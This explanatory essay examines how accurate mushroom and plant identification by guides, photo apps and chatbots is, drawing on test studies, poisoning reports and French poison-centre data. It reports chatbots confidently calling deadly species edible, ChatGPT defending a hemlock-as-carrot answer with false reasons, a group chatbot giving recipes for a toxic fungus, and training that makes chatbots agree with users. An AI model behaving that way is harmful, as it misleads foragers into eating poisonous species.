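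A single label for each species works badly when the danger depends on how the mushroom is prepared, who eats it or how much they eat. Couderc's French review of mushroom toxicology describes species once accepted as edible that turned out to be toxic when raw or deadly for certain people, and undoubtedly edible species that can kill people who eat too much of them. With the brown roll-rim (*Paxillus involutus*), the danger can stay hidden for years. *Fatal Immunohaemolysis after the Consumption of the Poison Pax Mushroom* reports on a 46-year-old man who had often eaten it with his wife over ten years, apparently without any trouble. Then one meal killed him within four days, while his wife had no symptoms.

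### Errors in the answer key

Anyone who tests an adviser on edibility needs an answer key that lists which specimens are safe to eat. Those answers usually come from the same literature as the guides, and the yellow knight shows that this literature can be wrong, or at least unsettled. An adviser that called the yellow knight edible would have scored a point in a test from 2000, but in France a few years later the same answer would have counted as a dangerous error.

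A few deadly specimens that the answer key wrongly lists as edible can change an app's miss rate a great deal. Suppose an evaluator shows an app 50 specimens that the key lists as deadly, and the app calls one of them edible, a miss rate of 2%. The test also includes five specimens of a species that the key lists as edible, and the app calls all five edible. If that species later proves deadly, the app has missed 6 of 55 deadly specimens, or about 11%.

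A larger test with the same answer key would not reveal the problem. If the app's makers took their labels from the same books as the evaluator, the app's errors would match those in the key and be scored as correct. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording the source and date of each label and by scoring disputed species separately.

Wrong labels probably cause far less harm than wrong identifications. There were twelve yellow knight poisonings in nine years, while French poison centres recorded more than 10,000 accidental mushroom poisonings in eight. But an evaluator who wants to show that deadly errors are extremely rare still has to worry about wrong labels, because errors in the answer key could easily outnumber the deadly errors the test is meant to find.

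### What reputation did in place of testing

Authorities have inspected mushrooms for much longer than anyone has tested mushroom books. From 1809, Paris required sellers to have their mushrooms inspected at a central market, and an 1812 Prussian law allowed the sale of only eight species, according to the Australian National Botanic Gardens. Buyers of mushroom books had to rely on reputation. *Mushroom Guides* (Ardis, 1976) reviewed the guides then in print to help amateurs choose one, and noted that several had been available for seventy years.

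*Edible Wild Mushrooms of North America* (Fischer and Bessette, 1992) had the usual credentials: two named authors and a university press. A mushroom magazine called it all the library a reader would need to enjoy wild mushrooms, and by 2013 it was in its ninth printing.

A named author, expert review and a long life in print are some evidence that a guide is reliable, but they don't measure how often readers go wrong. A named author has a reputation to lose, and other mycologists can report mistakes. An expert reviewer can spot a bad description, but already knows the mushrooms and can't easily judge what a beginner would do with the book. A long life in print could even count against a guide if nobody has revised its edibility labels. A publisher could measure the danger by giving beginners the book and a table of known specimens, some of them deadly, and counting how often they judge a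 deadly one edible.

Customer reviews have the same weakness as folk tests, because buyers who never pick a deadly lookalike can give five stars to a guide that would have led them to misidentify it.

### Guides apparently written by AI

In August 2023 the New York Mycological Society, a mushroom club, warned that Amazon was selling foraging guides that appeared to be written by AI. These books imitated the signals that buyers relied on. 404 Media's *‘Life or Death’* found 37 nutrition and health books by a "Dr. Kimberly Thorpe", all published in the previous several months. Her biography said she had a doctorate from the University of California, Davis, but a university spokesperson said it had no record of such a graduate.

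The New York Mycological Society (2023) pointed to unknown authors and to Latin names that don't exist in current taxonomy. *Mycologists warn of ‘life or death’ consequences* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Leon Frey, a British field mycologist, objected that some of the books gave "smell and taste" as an identifying feature, which could encourage beginners to taste unknown mushrooms. Experienced foragers do sometimes taste a specimen and spit it out, but the advice is reckless in a book for novices. These complaints are alarming, but they don't establish how many deadly species the books misdescribed. People make such errors too. 404 Media's own article said death caps can kill "within hours", when death usually takes days.

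It is also hard to prove that AI wrote the books. 404 Media ran the descriptions of two of them through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates how much of a text came from AI, and both scored above 85%. Samples that The Guardian sent to Originality.ai, a company that sells a similar detector, scored 100%. Public Citizen cautions that such programs sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated. Most of the Rhode Island guide matched a website, supposedly by a human author, that appeared to promote mushroom supplements, so the publisher may have copied it. Detector scores also don't measure accuracy, and human authorship doesn't guarantee it, since two readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, which had human authors, needed liver transplants.

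Amazon removed three titles after 404 Media sent it links. The company said its content guidelines applied to all books, however they were made, and later limited each author or publisher to three new titles a day. One publisher, Qarrar Press, had previously released as many as 30 guides in a day and had one for every state. Under the new limit, publishing a set of 50 would take 17 days. Amazon also requires self-published authors to disclose AI-generated text (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*). Neither rule requires anyone to check whether a guide describes death caps correctly.

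Later audits have looked for AI-written text but have not tested the advice. *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written* reports a scan of 558 books published that year. Originality.ai, which ran the scan and sells an AI detector, used samples and sales descriptions rather than whole books. It included only books with an average rating of at least four stars, so every book it flagged was well rated. One bestseller had 518 reviews averaging 4.7 stars and endorsements from experts who apparently don't exist. Some buyers noticed that a recipe's instructions didn't match its ingredients, but a buyer would have no way of noticing a comparable mistake in a mushroom guide, such as a missing lookalike.

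The one reported poisoning from an AI-generated guide remains unconfirmed. An anonymous Reddit user wrote that their whole family was hospitalised after relying on a mushroom guide that turned out to be AI-generated. Inquirer POP! reported in *Family poisoned after using AI-generated foraging book bought online* that the book's title began "Mushrooms UK" and that the family bought it from a major online retailer. Bored Panda contacted the poster but had no reply when it published *My Entire Family Was In Hospital*. Without knowing the species or the page the family relied on, nobody can tell whether the book was wrong or the family misread it.

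## How photo identification apps work, and how they did in tests

A photo app compares the mushroom with known species for the user and returns a name within seconds, often with a note on whether the species is edible. Someone using a printed guide makes the comparison themselves and can look at the gills again. Since 2020, poison centres and other researchers have tested such apps on mushrooms, plants and snakes. The share of correct names ranged from under 10% to over 90%. At least one app identified a dangerous species as a harmless one in every test that counted such errors.

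### From photograph to label

A digital photograph is a grid of coloured dots, called pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. An ordinary picture can contain several million of these numbers, as Qian Yaguan, a professor of AI, explains in 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026). The app passes them through the layers of a neural network. Early layers pick out edges and patches of colour, later ones combine these into parts, and the last ones respond to whole objects. *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification* lists cap shape, gill spacing, colour changes and surface texture among the useful features for mushrooms. The network learns these features from photographs that people have labelled, so nobody has to program them in.

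The network then gives a raw score to every species on a fixed list. Programs of this kind commonly turn the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula called softmax, in which e is about 2.718:

share of a species = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over every species on the list

Suppose an app can identify only three species. A photograph gets a raw score of 2 for the parasol mushroom, 1 for the death cap and 0 for the field mushroom. The formula turns these scores into shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the app displays "parasol mushroom". It then looks up the parasol in a table of species, finds the entry "edible" and displays that too.

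The edibility label therefore depends entirely on the name. A wrong name brings up the label for some other mushroom, and even the right name can bring up a label that is out of date, as the yellow knight's was in older books. App makers don't always advertise the process this way. The App Store listing for *Mushroom Identifier & Forage* invites users to "Instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI", and says further down that the results are predictions.

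### What gets lost on the way

A photograph leaves out much of what a mycologist would use. The naturalist James Common, comparing six apps in *The Best Fungi Identification Apps* (2026), points out that an ordinary picture often doesn't show gill attachment, spore colour, bruising or microscopic features. Smell never shows, and a picture from above hides the cup at the foot of a death cap. One group on iNaturalist, a site where people share and identify wildlife sightings, asks for at least three photographs of each fungus: one where it grows, one of the cap, and one of the stem and gills.

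Apps also do much worse when undergrowth covers part of the mushroom, the light is poor, somebody has cleaned the mushroom for cooking, or it is still at the button stage, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, an Australian news report. A death cap at the button stage is still wrapped in a white skin, so even a sharp photograph shows little of the cap and none of the gills.

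The part of a plant shown in a photograph affects how often apps identify it correctly. In *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications ability to identify herbaceous plants*, Campbell, Peacock and Bacon (2023) ran 280 photographs of flowers and 280 of leaves from 38 Irish species through six apps. The first suggestion was right for 55% of the flowers and 43% of the leaves. The species were the same, so much of the difference must come from what each part of the plant reveals.

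The network loses more information when it turns the picture into features. Qian says such networks rely heavily on texture rather than shape, and dim light, a slightly different angle or a bit of mud can cause errors. Fact-checkers in Hangzhou gave several AI tools the same mushroom photograph. Some tools labelled the mushroom poisonous, some gave only a genus and others explained how to identify it. All added a safety warning.

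Another problem is that the fixed list leaves out many species. In 2021 three popular apps covered 900, 530 and 210 species of fungi, according to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*. North America alone has more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushrooms, according to the US food code, which Claypool cites in *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*. The gap is less serious than it looks, because foragers mostly find common species and app makers presumably include those first. But a species missing from the list gets no share, and the shares of the listed species still add up to 100%. If someone showed the invented app a western destroying angel, the top name could only be parasol, death cap or field mushroom.

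The invented app then shows its user only the name "parasol mushroom" and leaves out the death cap's share of 24%. Some apps handle this better. Flora Incognita, a plant app, makes no suggestion if its best score is below 0.2, and offers more than one if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*. These cutoffs help only if the scores are reliable. A network can give a species a share of 90% and still be wrong far more than one time in ten, particularly on photographs unlike the ones it learned from.

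### How often the apps got the name right

Researchers in Victoria, Australia, tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to the state's poison centre and botanic gardens in 2020 and 2021. Part of their reason was a rise in poisonings after apps had wrongly identified poisonous species as edible. Three of the researchers put the photographs through each app independently, and an expert mycologist supplied the correct names. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) gives these shares of correct identifications:

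| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

Even the best app was wrong about half the time. Mushroom Identificator did worst of the apps on poisonous mushrooms in general but best on death caps, so someone choosing an app by its overall score would not have chosen the one that recognised the most death caps.

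These percentages are rough. The paper's 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's overall accuracy runs from 0% to 100%. If the sample size of 78 specimens were the only source of uncertainty, the interval would be about 38% to 60%, so the published one presumably reflects large differences between the three testers. Such differences would be odd, since the testers used the same photographs, but they may have cropped the pictures differently or run the apps on different dates.

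The death cap percentages probably come from very few mushrooms. All three fit 15 results per app (10, 9 and 4 correct), which is what five death caps and three testers would produce. The paper also counts three false identifications of death caps, two by Picture Mushroom and one by iNaturalist. The apps presumably named other mushrooms as death caps, which would be the safer kind of mistake.

The Australian researchers concluded that apps on their own could not rule out a poisonous mushroom, though they might become useful to toxicologists and the public. These results are dated, because the photographs are five or six years old and app makers can replace the network behind an app at any time without changing the app's name.

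A 2026 study in the journal npj Science of Food covered more tools, running more than 100 photographs of close to 60 species through 12 of them. According to the Australian news report, the best tool failed almost one time in seven, the worst failed more than nine times in ten, and one result identified a mushroom as an apple. The two sets of photographs differ too much for a direct comparison with the Victorian test, although the best tool's error rate was far lower than any in that test. That rate also includes errors of every kind, so it does not show how often the tool gave a deadly species the name of an edible one.

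Users would struggle to tell whether their app is at the high or low end of that range. Mushroom Identificator had more than a million downloads and an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 in October 2021, around the time it correctly identified about a third of the Victorian specimens.

Laboratory results don't help much either. *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification* describes a network trained on 2,500 images that scored over 92% in test trials. In such trials, the test photographs often come from the same collection as the training photographs, and they show only species the network was trained to recognize. A forager's photograph comes from outside that collection and may show a species the network has never seen.

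Laypeople also did badly in a German study, *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, correctly naming an average of two out of 12 local fungi and judging edibility correctly for 36%. Even the apps of 2021 would probably have named more of them correctly. But an app wouldn't necessarily make such people safer, because someone who can't name a mushroom has a good reason not to pick it, and loses that reason if the app confidently gives the wrong name.

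### Dangerous species with harmless names

A wrong name matters most when it identifies a poisonous species as an edible one. The Belgian Poison Centre counted these errors in October 2020. In *The identification of mushrooms from pictures by mycologists versus an online identification tool*, Moens, Van Baelen and colleagues used photographs that victims or bystanders had taken in real cases reported to Belgian and French poison centres. The photographs showed 162 mushrooms, 63 of them toxic. A mycologist identified each mushroom from the pictures, and the researchers then ran the same pictures through the recognition tool on a Belgian nature website. They accepted a name only if the tool reported a certainty of at least 66.7%.

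With the original pictures, the tool reached that level for just 13 mushrooms and named ten of them correctly. After the researchers resized the pictures to suit the tool, the number of confident names rose to 51. Of these, 18 were for toxic mushrooms. Nine were correct, one was the name of another toxic species, and eight were names of non-toxic or edible species. Those eight were 44% of the toxic mushrooms the tool named with confidence, but 13% of all 63 toxic mushrooms, because it gave no confident name for the other 45.

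The tool's certainty scores did not reliably match how often it was right. If they had, at least two-thirds of its confident identifications would have been correct. The poster gives the overall total as 27 out of 51 (53%), but its separate figures for toxic and non-toxic mushrooms add up to 33 (65%), which would be close to the stated certainty. For toxic mushrooms alone, the tool was right only half the time.

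By the same counts, the tool confidently gave 40 mushrooms a non-toxic name, and eight of them, or one in five, were toxic. Foragers would normally pick a smaller share of toxic mushrooms than appears in a poison centre's files. If 5% of the mushrooms had been toxic instead of 39%, and the tool had made errors at the same rates, about one in 50 of the mushrooms it confidently named as non-toxic would have been toxic. That risk is still too high for deciding what to eat, though many of the toxic mushrooms would cause only a stomach upset.

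Plant apps have made the same kind of error. In *Plant identification applications do not reliably identify toxic and edible plants*, Long, Townesmith and colleagues (2023) tested four apps on 16 species from the American Midwest that foragers might pick or confuse with food. Five were edible, eight were toxic, and three could be toxic if harvested or prepared wrongly. The apps got the species right 58% of the time and the genus 76%. For five of the eleven toxic or potentially toxic species, at least one app gave the name of an edible species.

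A species counts towards the five in this last result if any app made such a mistake on even one photograph of it, so the result is not a miss rate of 45%. Testing more apps or photographs could raise the count but never lower it, even if each app stayed just as good. The result shows that these errors are not confined to one species, but it is weak evidence of how often a forager would encounter one.

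Newer general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots, can also name mushrooms from photographs. Quesma, a software company, tested a range of 2026 models on 1,040 photographs of 55 species found in Poland, usually 20 of each. Volunteers in Denmark had contributed the photographs to a national atlas, and experts had checked the names, sometimes using DNA. Quesma asked each model for only the five most likely species, so the answers had no place for a warning.

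Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 64% of its first guesses correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51%. The best Gemini models gave about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms the name of an edible species, and Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, did so for over a third. Since the photographs come from a public collection, some models may have been trained on them, in which case they would do worse on a forager's new picture.

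The danger varied greatly by species. Quesma found that, across all models, death caps were correctly named 46% of the time and mistaken for an edible species, such as the related grisette, 17% of the time. The models did worse with the fool's funnel, a small white mushroom that contains muscarine, giving it an edible name 49% of the time. The hornbeam bolete, which is edible, had one of the lowest scores in the test, at 9% correct, but this hardly matters because 73% of the answers were other edible species.

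In a follow-up, Quesma gave nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked, as a forager might, "What mushroom is that?" The models could now answer freely, and nearly every wrong answer came with a caution. Only one of the 3,240 answers gave a poisonous mushroom an edible name with no warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim as a shiitake. The models were no better at naming mushrooms than before, and some were worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 54% to 32% correct, but it asked for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, every time its guess was wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 81% of its wrong guesses.

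This improves on an app that shows only a name, but how much depends on how people respond to an answer that names a popular edible mushroom and then tells them not to eat it. An evaluator could reasonably score that answer as a warning, but a hungry user might remember only the name "shiitake".

### A check from snake apps

Identifying venomous snakes poses the same problem as identifying deadly mushrooms. In *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management*, Hosemann, Gries and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 digital tools that cover snakebite and tested three presented as using AI to identify snakes. They used 24 photographs from iNaturalist, two of each of 12 medically important venomous species.

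| Result | Snake ID – reptile identifier | Frog Identifier Reptile ID |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 2 | 13 |
| Another venomous species | 7 | 9 |
| A nonvenomous species | 10 | 1 |
| No snake detected | 5 | 1 |

The other tool, AI.Nature, returned no result for any photograph. Hosemann and colleagues had already excluded apps with unrealistic claims or consistently poor ratings. One developer they came across claimed an accuracy of more than 100%. Identification apps in general may therefore be worse than the ones tested.

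Frog Identifier Reptile ID named barely half the snakes correctly, but it identified a venomous snake as harmless only once. It confused one venomous species with another nine times. A bitten person would still have gone to hospital after those errors, although they could mislead a doctor who relied on the app to choose an antivenom. One dangerous error in 24 is too few to estimate a rate. Every snake in the test was venomous, so an app that always answered "venomous" would have made no dangerous errors.

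### Why one app gets different scores

PictureThis, a popular plant app, correctly named 94% of the plants in a test by Long and colleagues but only 74% in a test in Queensland. *Accuracy of plant identification applications to identify plants in suspected poisoning cases* (McNeill, Knoeckel and colleagues, 2024), the Queensland study, used pictures from 25 calls to the state's poison centre. Six researchers ran the pictures through six apps and compared the results with a botanist's identification. PlantSnap was the least accurate, at 38%, and researchers using the same app sometimes got different answers.

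The plants were different as well as the photographs, so the 20-point drop can't all be due to picture quality. But it is plausible that a worried parent holding a chewed leaf takes a worse picture than a researcher who has gone out to photograph plants. The designs differ in other ways too:

| Test | Source of the photographs | Dangerous cases | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian mushroom test | Cases sent to a poison centre and botanic gardens | Probably five death caps, plus other poisonous species, among 78 specimens | The mycologist's identification |
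| Moens and colleagues | Victims and bystanders | 63 toxic mushrooms of 162 | The mycologist's identification, if the tool was at least 66.7% certain |
| Long and colleagues | Plants photographed at several stages of growth | 11 potentially toxic species of 16 | Species and genus, scored separately |
| McNeill and colleagues | Real poison centre cases | 25 suspected poisonings | The botanist's identification |
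| Hosemann and colleagues | iNaturalist users | All 24 photographs | The exact species |
| Quesma | Volunteers in Denmark | About 360 photographs of 1,040 | The exact species, as first guess or among five |

The scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking of apps. Under Campbell and colleagues' strict rule, an app got a point only if its first suggestion was the right species. iNaturalist did so for under 4% of the flowers, compared with 36% for PlantSnap. Under their lenient rule, apps also earned points for the right genus or family and for correct suggestions lower down the list. iNaturalist then averaged 6.45 out of a possible 8 for flowers, and PlantSnap 6.41. The ranking changed mainly because iNaturalist often suggests a genus before a species.

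For a forager, the genus alone can be a better answer than a species. Knowing only that a mushroom is an *Amanita* is good reason to leave it alone, whereas the wrong species name may lead someone to eat a death cap as a grisette. iNaturalist's 27% score on death caps in Australia could have counted genus-only answers as misses, in which case the app did better than the score suggests.

Lenient scoring has the opposite fault. In Common's comparison, an app earns 0.6 points if the correct species is its fourth suggestion. That is reasonable for a naturalist who wants a shortlist to check. But if an app listed three edible mushrooms ahead of the death cap, it would earn more than half marks for an answer that could kill someone who read only the first suggestion. None of the ten fungi in Common's comparison is a death cap or a related species.

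The identifications treated as correct were not all equally reliable either. The mycologist in the Belgian test worked from the same pictures as the tool, so if the mycologist misjudged a mushroom that the tool identified correctly, the tool would have been marked wrong. For the same reason, the test can't show how accurate mycologists are with photographs, even though the study recommends consulting them. The DNA checks behind some of Quesma's photographs are a stronger standard.

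### Between the name and the meal

All these tests score the name an app gives, and the reports do not describe anyone checking the edibility label beside it. An app could do well in such a test and still tell users that a correctly named yellow knight is good to eat. The reports also do not track what users do with the answer. Some people will ignore a reassuring name, and others will eat the mushroom despite a warning. Dimitrova and colleagues also worry that someone who has already eaten a mushroom may trust a harmless name and put off calling a doctor. They cite the French food safety agency, which advises against eating any mushroom identified only by an app.

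The tests also use a fixed set of photographs, whereas a forager can keep trying. Someone who gets no answer, or one they don't want, may crop the picture, move into better light or open another app, and stop when an app gives the name of a familiar edible mushroom. Moens and colleagues did something similar when they resized their pictures. Confident identifications of the same mushrooms rose from 13 to 51, and confident wrong ones rose from three to at least 18.

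## Poisonings after chatbot advice, and what such reports can show

People can suggest a mushroom's name to a chatbot, dispute its reply or ask it for a recipe, and what they write can change the answer. Someone who doubts a photo app's answer can do little except take another picture. Journalists have reported several poisonings and near misses after people consulted chatbots or apps. In the autumn of 2026, French toxicologists suspected that AI had contributed to a jump in mushroom poisonings. These reports show that AI advice can be dangerously wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

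### Guesses, arguments and recipes

A photo app works only from the picture, while a chatbot's reply also depends on the whole conversation so far. If a user writes that a mushroom looks like a shiitake, that guess can affect the chatbot's answer. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so this training can make chatbots agree too readily.

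An AI tool's wrong answer may have led a Japanese man in his seventies to eat poisonous mushrooms. According to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025), he picked wild mushrooms on 3 November 2025 that he thought were shiitake or oyster mushrooms. The next day he tried to show them to staff at a botanical garden, but nobody was available, so he sent a photograph to an AI tool. It answered that they were edible shiitake or oyster mushrooms. He grilled and ate them, began vomiting about 30 minutes later and went to hospital, but recovered fully. A museum and Wakayama city's health division identified the mushrooms as tsukiyotake, a poisonous species that people often mistake for edible ones.

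An AI that can't tell a shiitake from an oyster mushroom can't reliably rule out a third species. But the man took the answer as confirmation because both mushrooms are edible and both matched his own guess. The article does not say how he worded his question, and the AI may have reached the same answer from the photograph alone.

Users may also ask how to cook a mushroom without asking whether it is safe to eat. In 2024 Meta added a chatbot called FungiFriend to a Facebook group of 13,500 members where beginners ask for help with identification. One member asked it how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*, a fungus that accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one death. FungiFriend called it "edible but rare" and suggested sautéing it in butter, adding it to soup or pickling it, according to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips*. The member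 had supplied the name, so better image recognition would not have helped. Public Citizen reports that an early version of Google's AI search gave step-by-step instructions for cooking the western destroying angel. Neither incident led to a reported poisoning.

Rick Claypool, who investigates such tools for Public Citizen, told 404 Media that when someone gives bad advice in a group, other members can correct it. A conversation with a chatbot is private, and Claypool expects it to attract beginners who are embarrassed to ask people.

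Chatbots can also defend a wrong answer. In January 2026 a YouTuber called Kristi published screenshots of a friend's conversation with ChatGPT. *Woman 'nearly died' after ChatGPT gave her incorrect advice over poisonous plant* (Rosemurgey, 2026) reports that the friend photographed a plant in her backyard and asked what it was. ChatGPT identified it as carrot foliage and gave the feathery leaves as a reason for its confidence. It also listed several lookalikes, including poison hemlock, which is deadly. When she asked whether the plant was hemlock, ChatGPT repeatedly told her it was not. After she sent a second photograph, it said the plant lacked hemlock's smooth, hollow stems with purple blotches, although the photograph appeared to show them.

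The friend got a list of lookalikes, as a good field guide would provide, and it included the right name. But the reasons given for ruling that name out were false, and they could make the answer look more thoroughly checked than a name alone from an app.

The friend then put the same pictures into another ChatGPT window, and this time it identified the plant as poisonous. Nobody ate the plant. The answer may have changed because the new conversation did not already contain several replies calling the plant a carrot. Chance may also have played a part, because chatbots normally generate text with some randomness and can answer the same question differently.

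### Cases in which somebody ate the mushrooms

In the most serious of the recent cases, the Wuhan family of three ate mushrooms that resembled termite mushrooms. A parent who claimed years of experience had picked them on a hill outside the city and checked a photograph with AI as an extra precaution. The nine-year-old son was in fairly good spirits when he reached hospital, and his blood tests showed only mild liver trouble. His liver enzymes rose overnight from 1.5 to ten times the normal level, and later to more than 100 times. Doctors filtered his blood and replaced his plasma, and the enzymes began to fall on the third day.

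These details come from 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), published on 5 August by the health service of the newspaper People's Daily. According to the headline, a four-year-old girl was in intensive care, but the patient was almost certainly the nine-year-old boy, because the text describes his treatment in detail and quotes the hospital's head of paediatrics. The Wuhan newspaper 长江日报 also describes a nine-year-old boy.

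The two accounts also differ on the AI's answer. In 长江日报 the AI identified the mushrooms as non-toxic, while in 人民日报健康客户端 it gave no warning that they were poisonous. Either answer could reassure a parent who had asked only whether the mushrooms were safe, but a developer would need to know which failure to fix. It is also unclear how much the answer mattered, since a parent who trusted their own experience might have cooked the mushrooms anyway.

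In July 2026 a resident of Guizhou, in south-western China, cooked wild mushrooms after an AI tool identified them as "non-toxic", and all three members of the family were poisoned. 张 and 胡 report the case but do not name the species or the tool, or say what happened to the family afterwards.

In another Chinese case, reported in June 2026, a user of the chatbot Doubao ate a wild mushroom despite the AI's explicit warnings and suffered acute kidney failure. The source is OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China*, an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. The entry is weak evidence because its summary is AI-generated and names no species. If the summary is accurate, though, warnings like those Quesma found on nearly every wrong answer do not always stop people from eating a mushroom.

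Such cases began before chatbots. In 2015 a family of four in Oregon went to hospital after eating toxic mushrooms that an app had reportedly identified as edible, according to Public Citizen. In 2022 a man in Ohio needed emergency treatment after eating mushrooms from his backyard that an app had identified as edible. They were a deadly *Amanita*, possibly the eastern destroying angel. He later told a newspaper that he would not have picked them without his phone. His statement is better evidence of influence than exists for the Wuhan family, although patients do not always remember accurately why they did something.

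Public Citizen also repeats a story from a moderator of the Facebook group that later received FungiFriend. The moderator's friend used Google Lens, an image search tool, on some mushrooms. The tool identified them as parasols and rated them "Choice edible". They were a different species, nicknamed "the vomiter". The friend and their spouse ate a panful and were ill for hours.

Much of this evidence, particularly about what the AI answered, rests on one person's account:

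| Case | Evidence for the species | Evidence for the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon family, 2015 | None given beyond "toxic" | A news report |
| Ohio man, 2022 | An *Amanita*, exact species uncertain | The man's own account |
| Google Lens couple, told in 2022 | The moderator's identification | The moderator's second-hand account |
| FungiFriend, 2024 | The member named it in the question | One group member's account |
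| Wakayama man, November 2025 | Museum and city health division | Apparently the man's own account |
| Poison hemlock, January 2026 | Google Lens and a second ChatGPT conversation | Screenshots that a friend published |
| Doubao user, reported June 2026 | None | An AI-generated summary |
| Guizhou family, July 2026 | None | A brief news report |
| Wuhan family, reported August 2026 | Symptoms that fit amatoxins | Apparently the family's account |

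Nobody was poisoned in the hemlock case, though it has the best record of the AI's answers. The Wakayama case has the best identification, but SoraNews24 doesn't name the AI tool or give a full transcript.

### The French autumn of 2026

French poison centres recorded nearly 500 mushroom poisonings in September 2026 and more than 200 in the first weeks of October, according to *Mushroom picking* (Service Public, 2026), an official notice. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026), a radio item that warns listeners not to ask ChatGPT about their mushrooms, reports 700 cases, presumably the sum of those two counts. A year earlier, the centres took almost three months, from July to late September, to record about 500, according to *Mushroom picking* (ANSES, 2025), from the French food safety agency.

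The rise was steeper around Bordeaux. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) reports 211 poisonings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, up from 74 in October 2025. Magali Labadie, who heads Bordeaux's poison centre, wants foragers to stop relying on identification software altogether. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that specialists who track poisonings told the public in November that they suspected AI had caused the increase.

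These specialists should be taken seriously because their colleagues talk to the patients. But none of the warnings gives the number of patients who had used AI. Service Public attributes only "some cases" of confusion to wrong answers from apps. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Bilan 2019 des intoxications* (2020) shows that the poison centres had already seen such cases in the 2019 season, about three years before ChatGPT's release.

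French centres have a way to count these patients. In October 2022 they introduced a questionnaire on how callers with symptoms after a mushroom meal had identified the mushrooms. Staff also went back over the records since July to fill in the answers. ANSES's *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023) gives the results for that season. The centres had this information for 660 meals of foraged mushrooms. In 494 of them, or three-quarters, nobody had tried to identify the mushrooms by any of the listed means. Someone had used an app to help identify the mushrooms in 19 meals, which poisoned 30 people.

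The previous year's count was six people, so poisonings involving apps seem to have risen fivefold. Much of that increase could come from the new questionnaire, which nearly halved missing information. The published results also have no separate category for chatbots, so a centre could have recorded a ChatGPT answer under "smartphone application" or under "internet".

Weather is a strong rival explanation for the jump in 2026. The monthly counts in the ANSES report varied enormously before chatbots were in common use:

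| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 38 | 493 | 221 | 124 | 195 | 132 | 380 |
| October | 271 | 529 | 293 | 1,157 | 764 | 603 | 1,018 |

September 2017 had about as many cases as September 2026. Between October 2018 and October 2019, the national count nearly quadrupled, a bigger rise than the one around Bordeaux. Nouvelle-Aquitaine accounted for 16.9% of the poisonous meals in the 2022 season. If it had the same share of patients in October 2022, it had about 170, not far below the 211 of October 2026. The unusual figure may therefore be the low count of 74 in 2025.

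The ANSES working group, which included Labadie, concluded that the weather seemed to influence the number of poisonings more than public warnings did. In a statement published by the Assemblée nationale, the health ministry attributed the many poisonings of summer 2021 to weather that made picking earlier and more intense. In August 2023, cases were at twice the previous year's level, and O'Donoghue (2023) reported that rain had brought the season forward.

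For AI to explain the whole increase around Bordeaux, it would have to account for 137 of the 211 patients, or 65%. In 2022, apps played a part in only 3% of the French meals for which the centres had this information. AI use has grown a great deal since then, but a share more than 20 times as large should be easy to see in the questionnaires. France's full-season totals are also evidence against this explanation. According to ANSES and Food Safety News, there were 2,025 cases in 2019, but only 1,482 in 2023 and 1,363 in 2024, when chatbots were spreading quickly.

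AI probably contributed to some of the poisonings in 2026, but the weather and the number of foragers probably explain most of the rise. These causes could also have combined, because a plentiful season attracts beginners, who may be more likely to use their phones for advice. AI may also have raised the number of reported cases without causing more poisonings. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) describes thousands of people phoning poison centres after alarming AI answers, and some people with mild symptoms might not have called before.

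### From one case to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and to refute a developer's claim that its app never makes such mistakes. The French questionnaire included two. In one, an app named a poisonous parasol as the edible species, and in the other it named the livid entoloma, which is also poisonous, as the edible fairy ring mushroom. A mycologist identified the mushrooms for the poison centre in both cases.

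In a third meal, the app correctly identified a clouded funnel, which is edible if well cooked. For the remaining 16 meals, the centres had the app's answer, the mycologist's or neither, but never both. The evidence therefore falls well short of showing that all 19 meals were poisonings caused by apps.

Even illness right after a meal can wrongly suggest that a mushroom was misidentified. Claypool identified some honey mushrooms with books, websites and an app, ate them, and then read about the deadly galerina. His heart raced, he fell over and he called an ambulance. The app had been right, and he had suffered a panic attack, perhaps with mild indigestion from undercooked mushrooms. A reporter who learned of the case while he was in the emergency room could have written another story about AI poisoning a forager.

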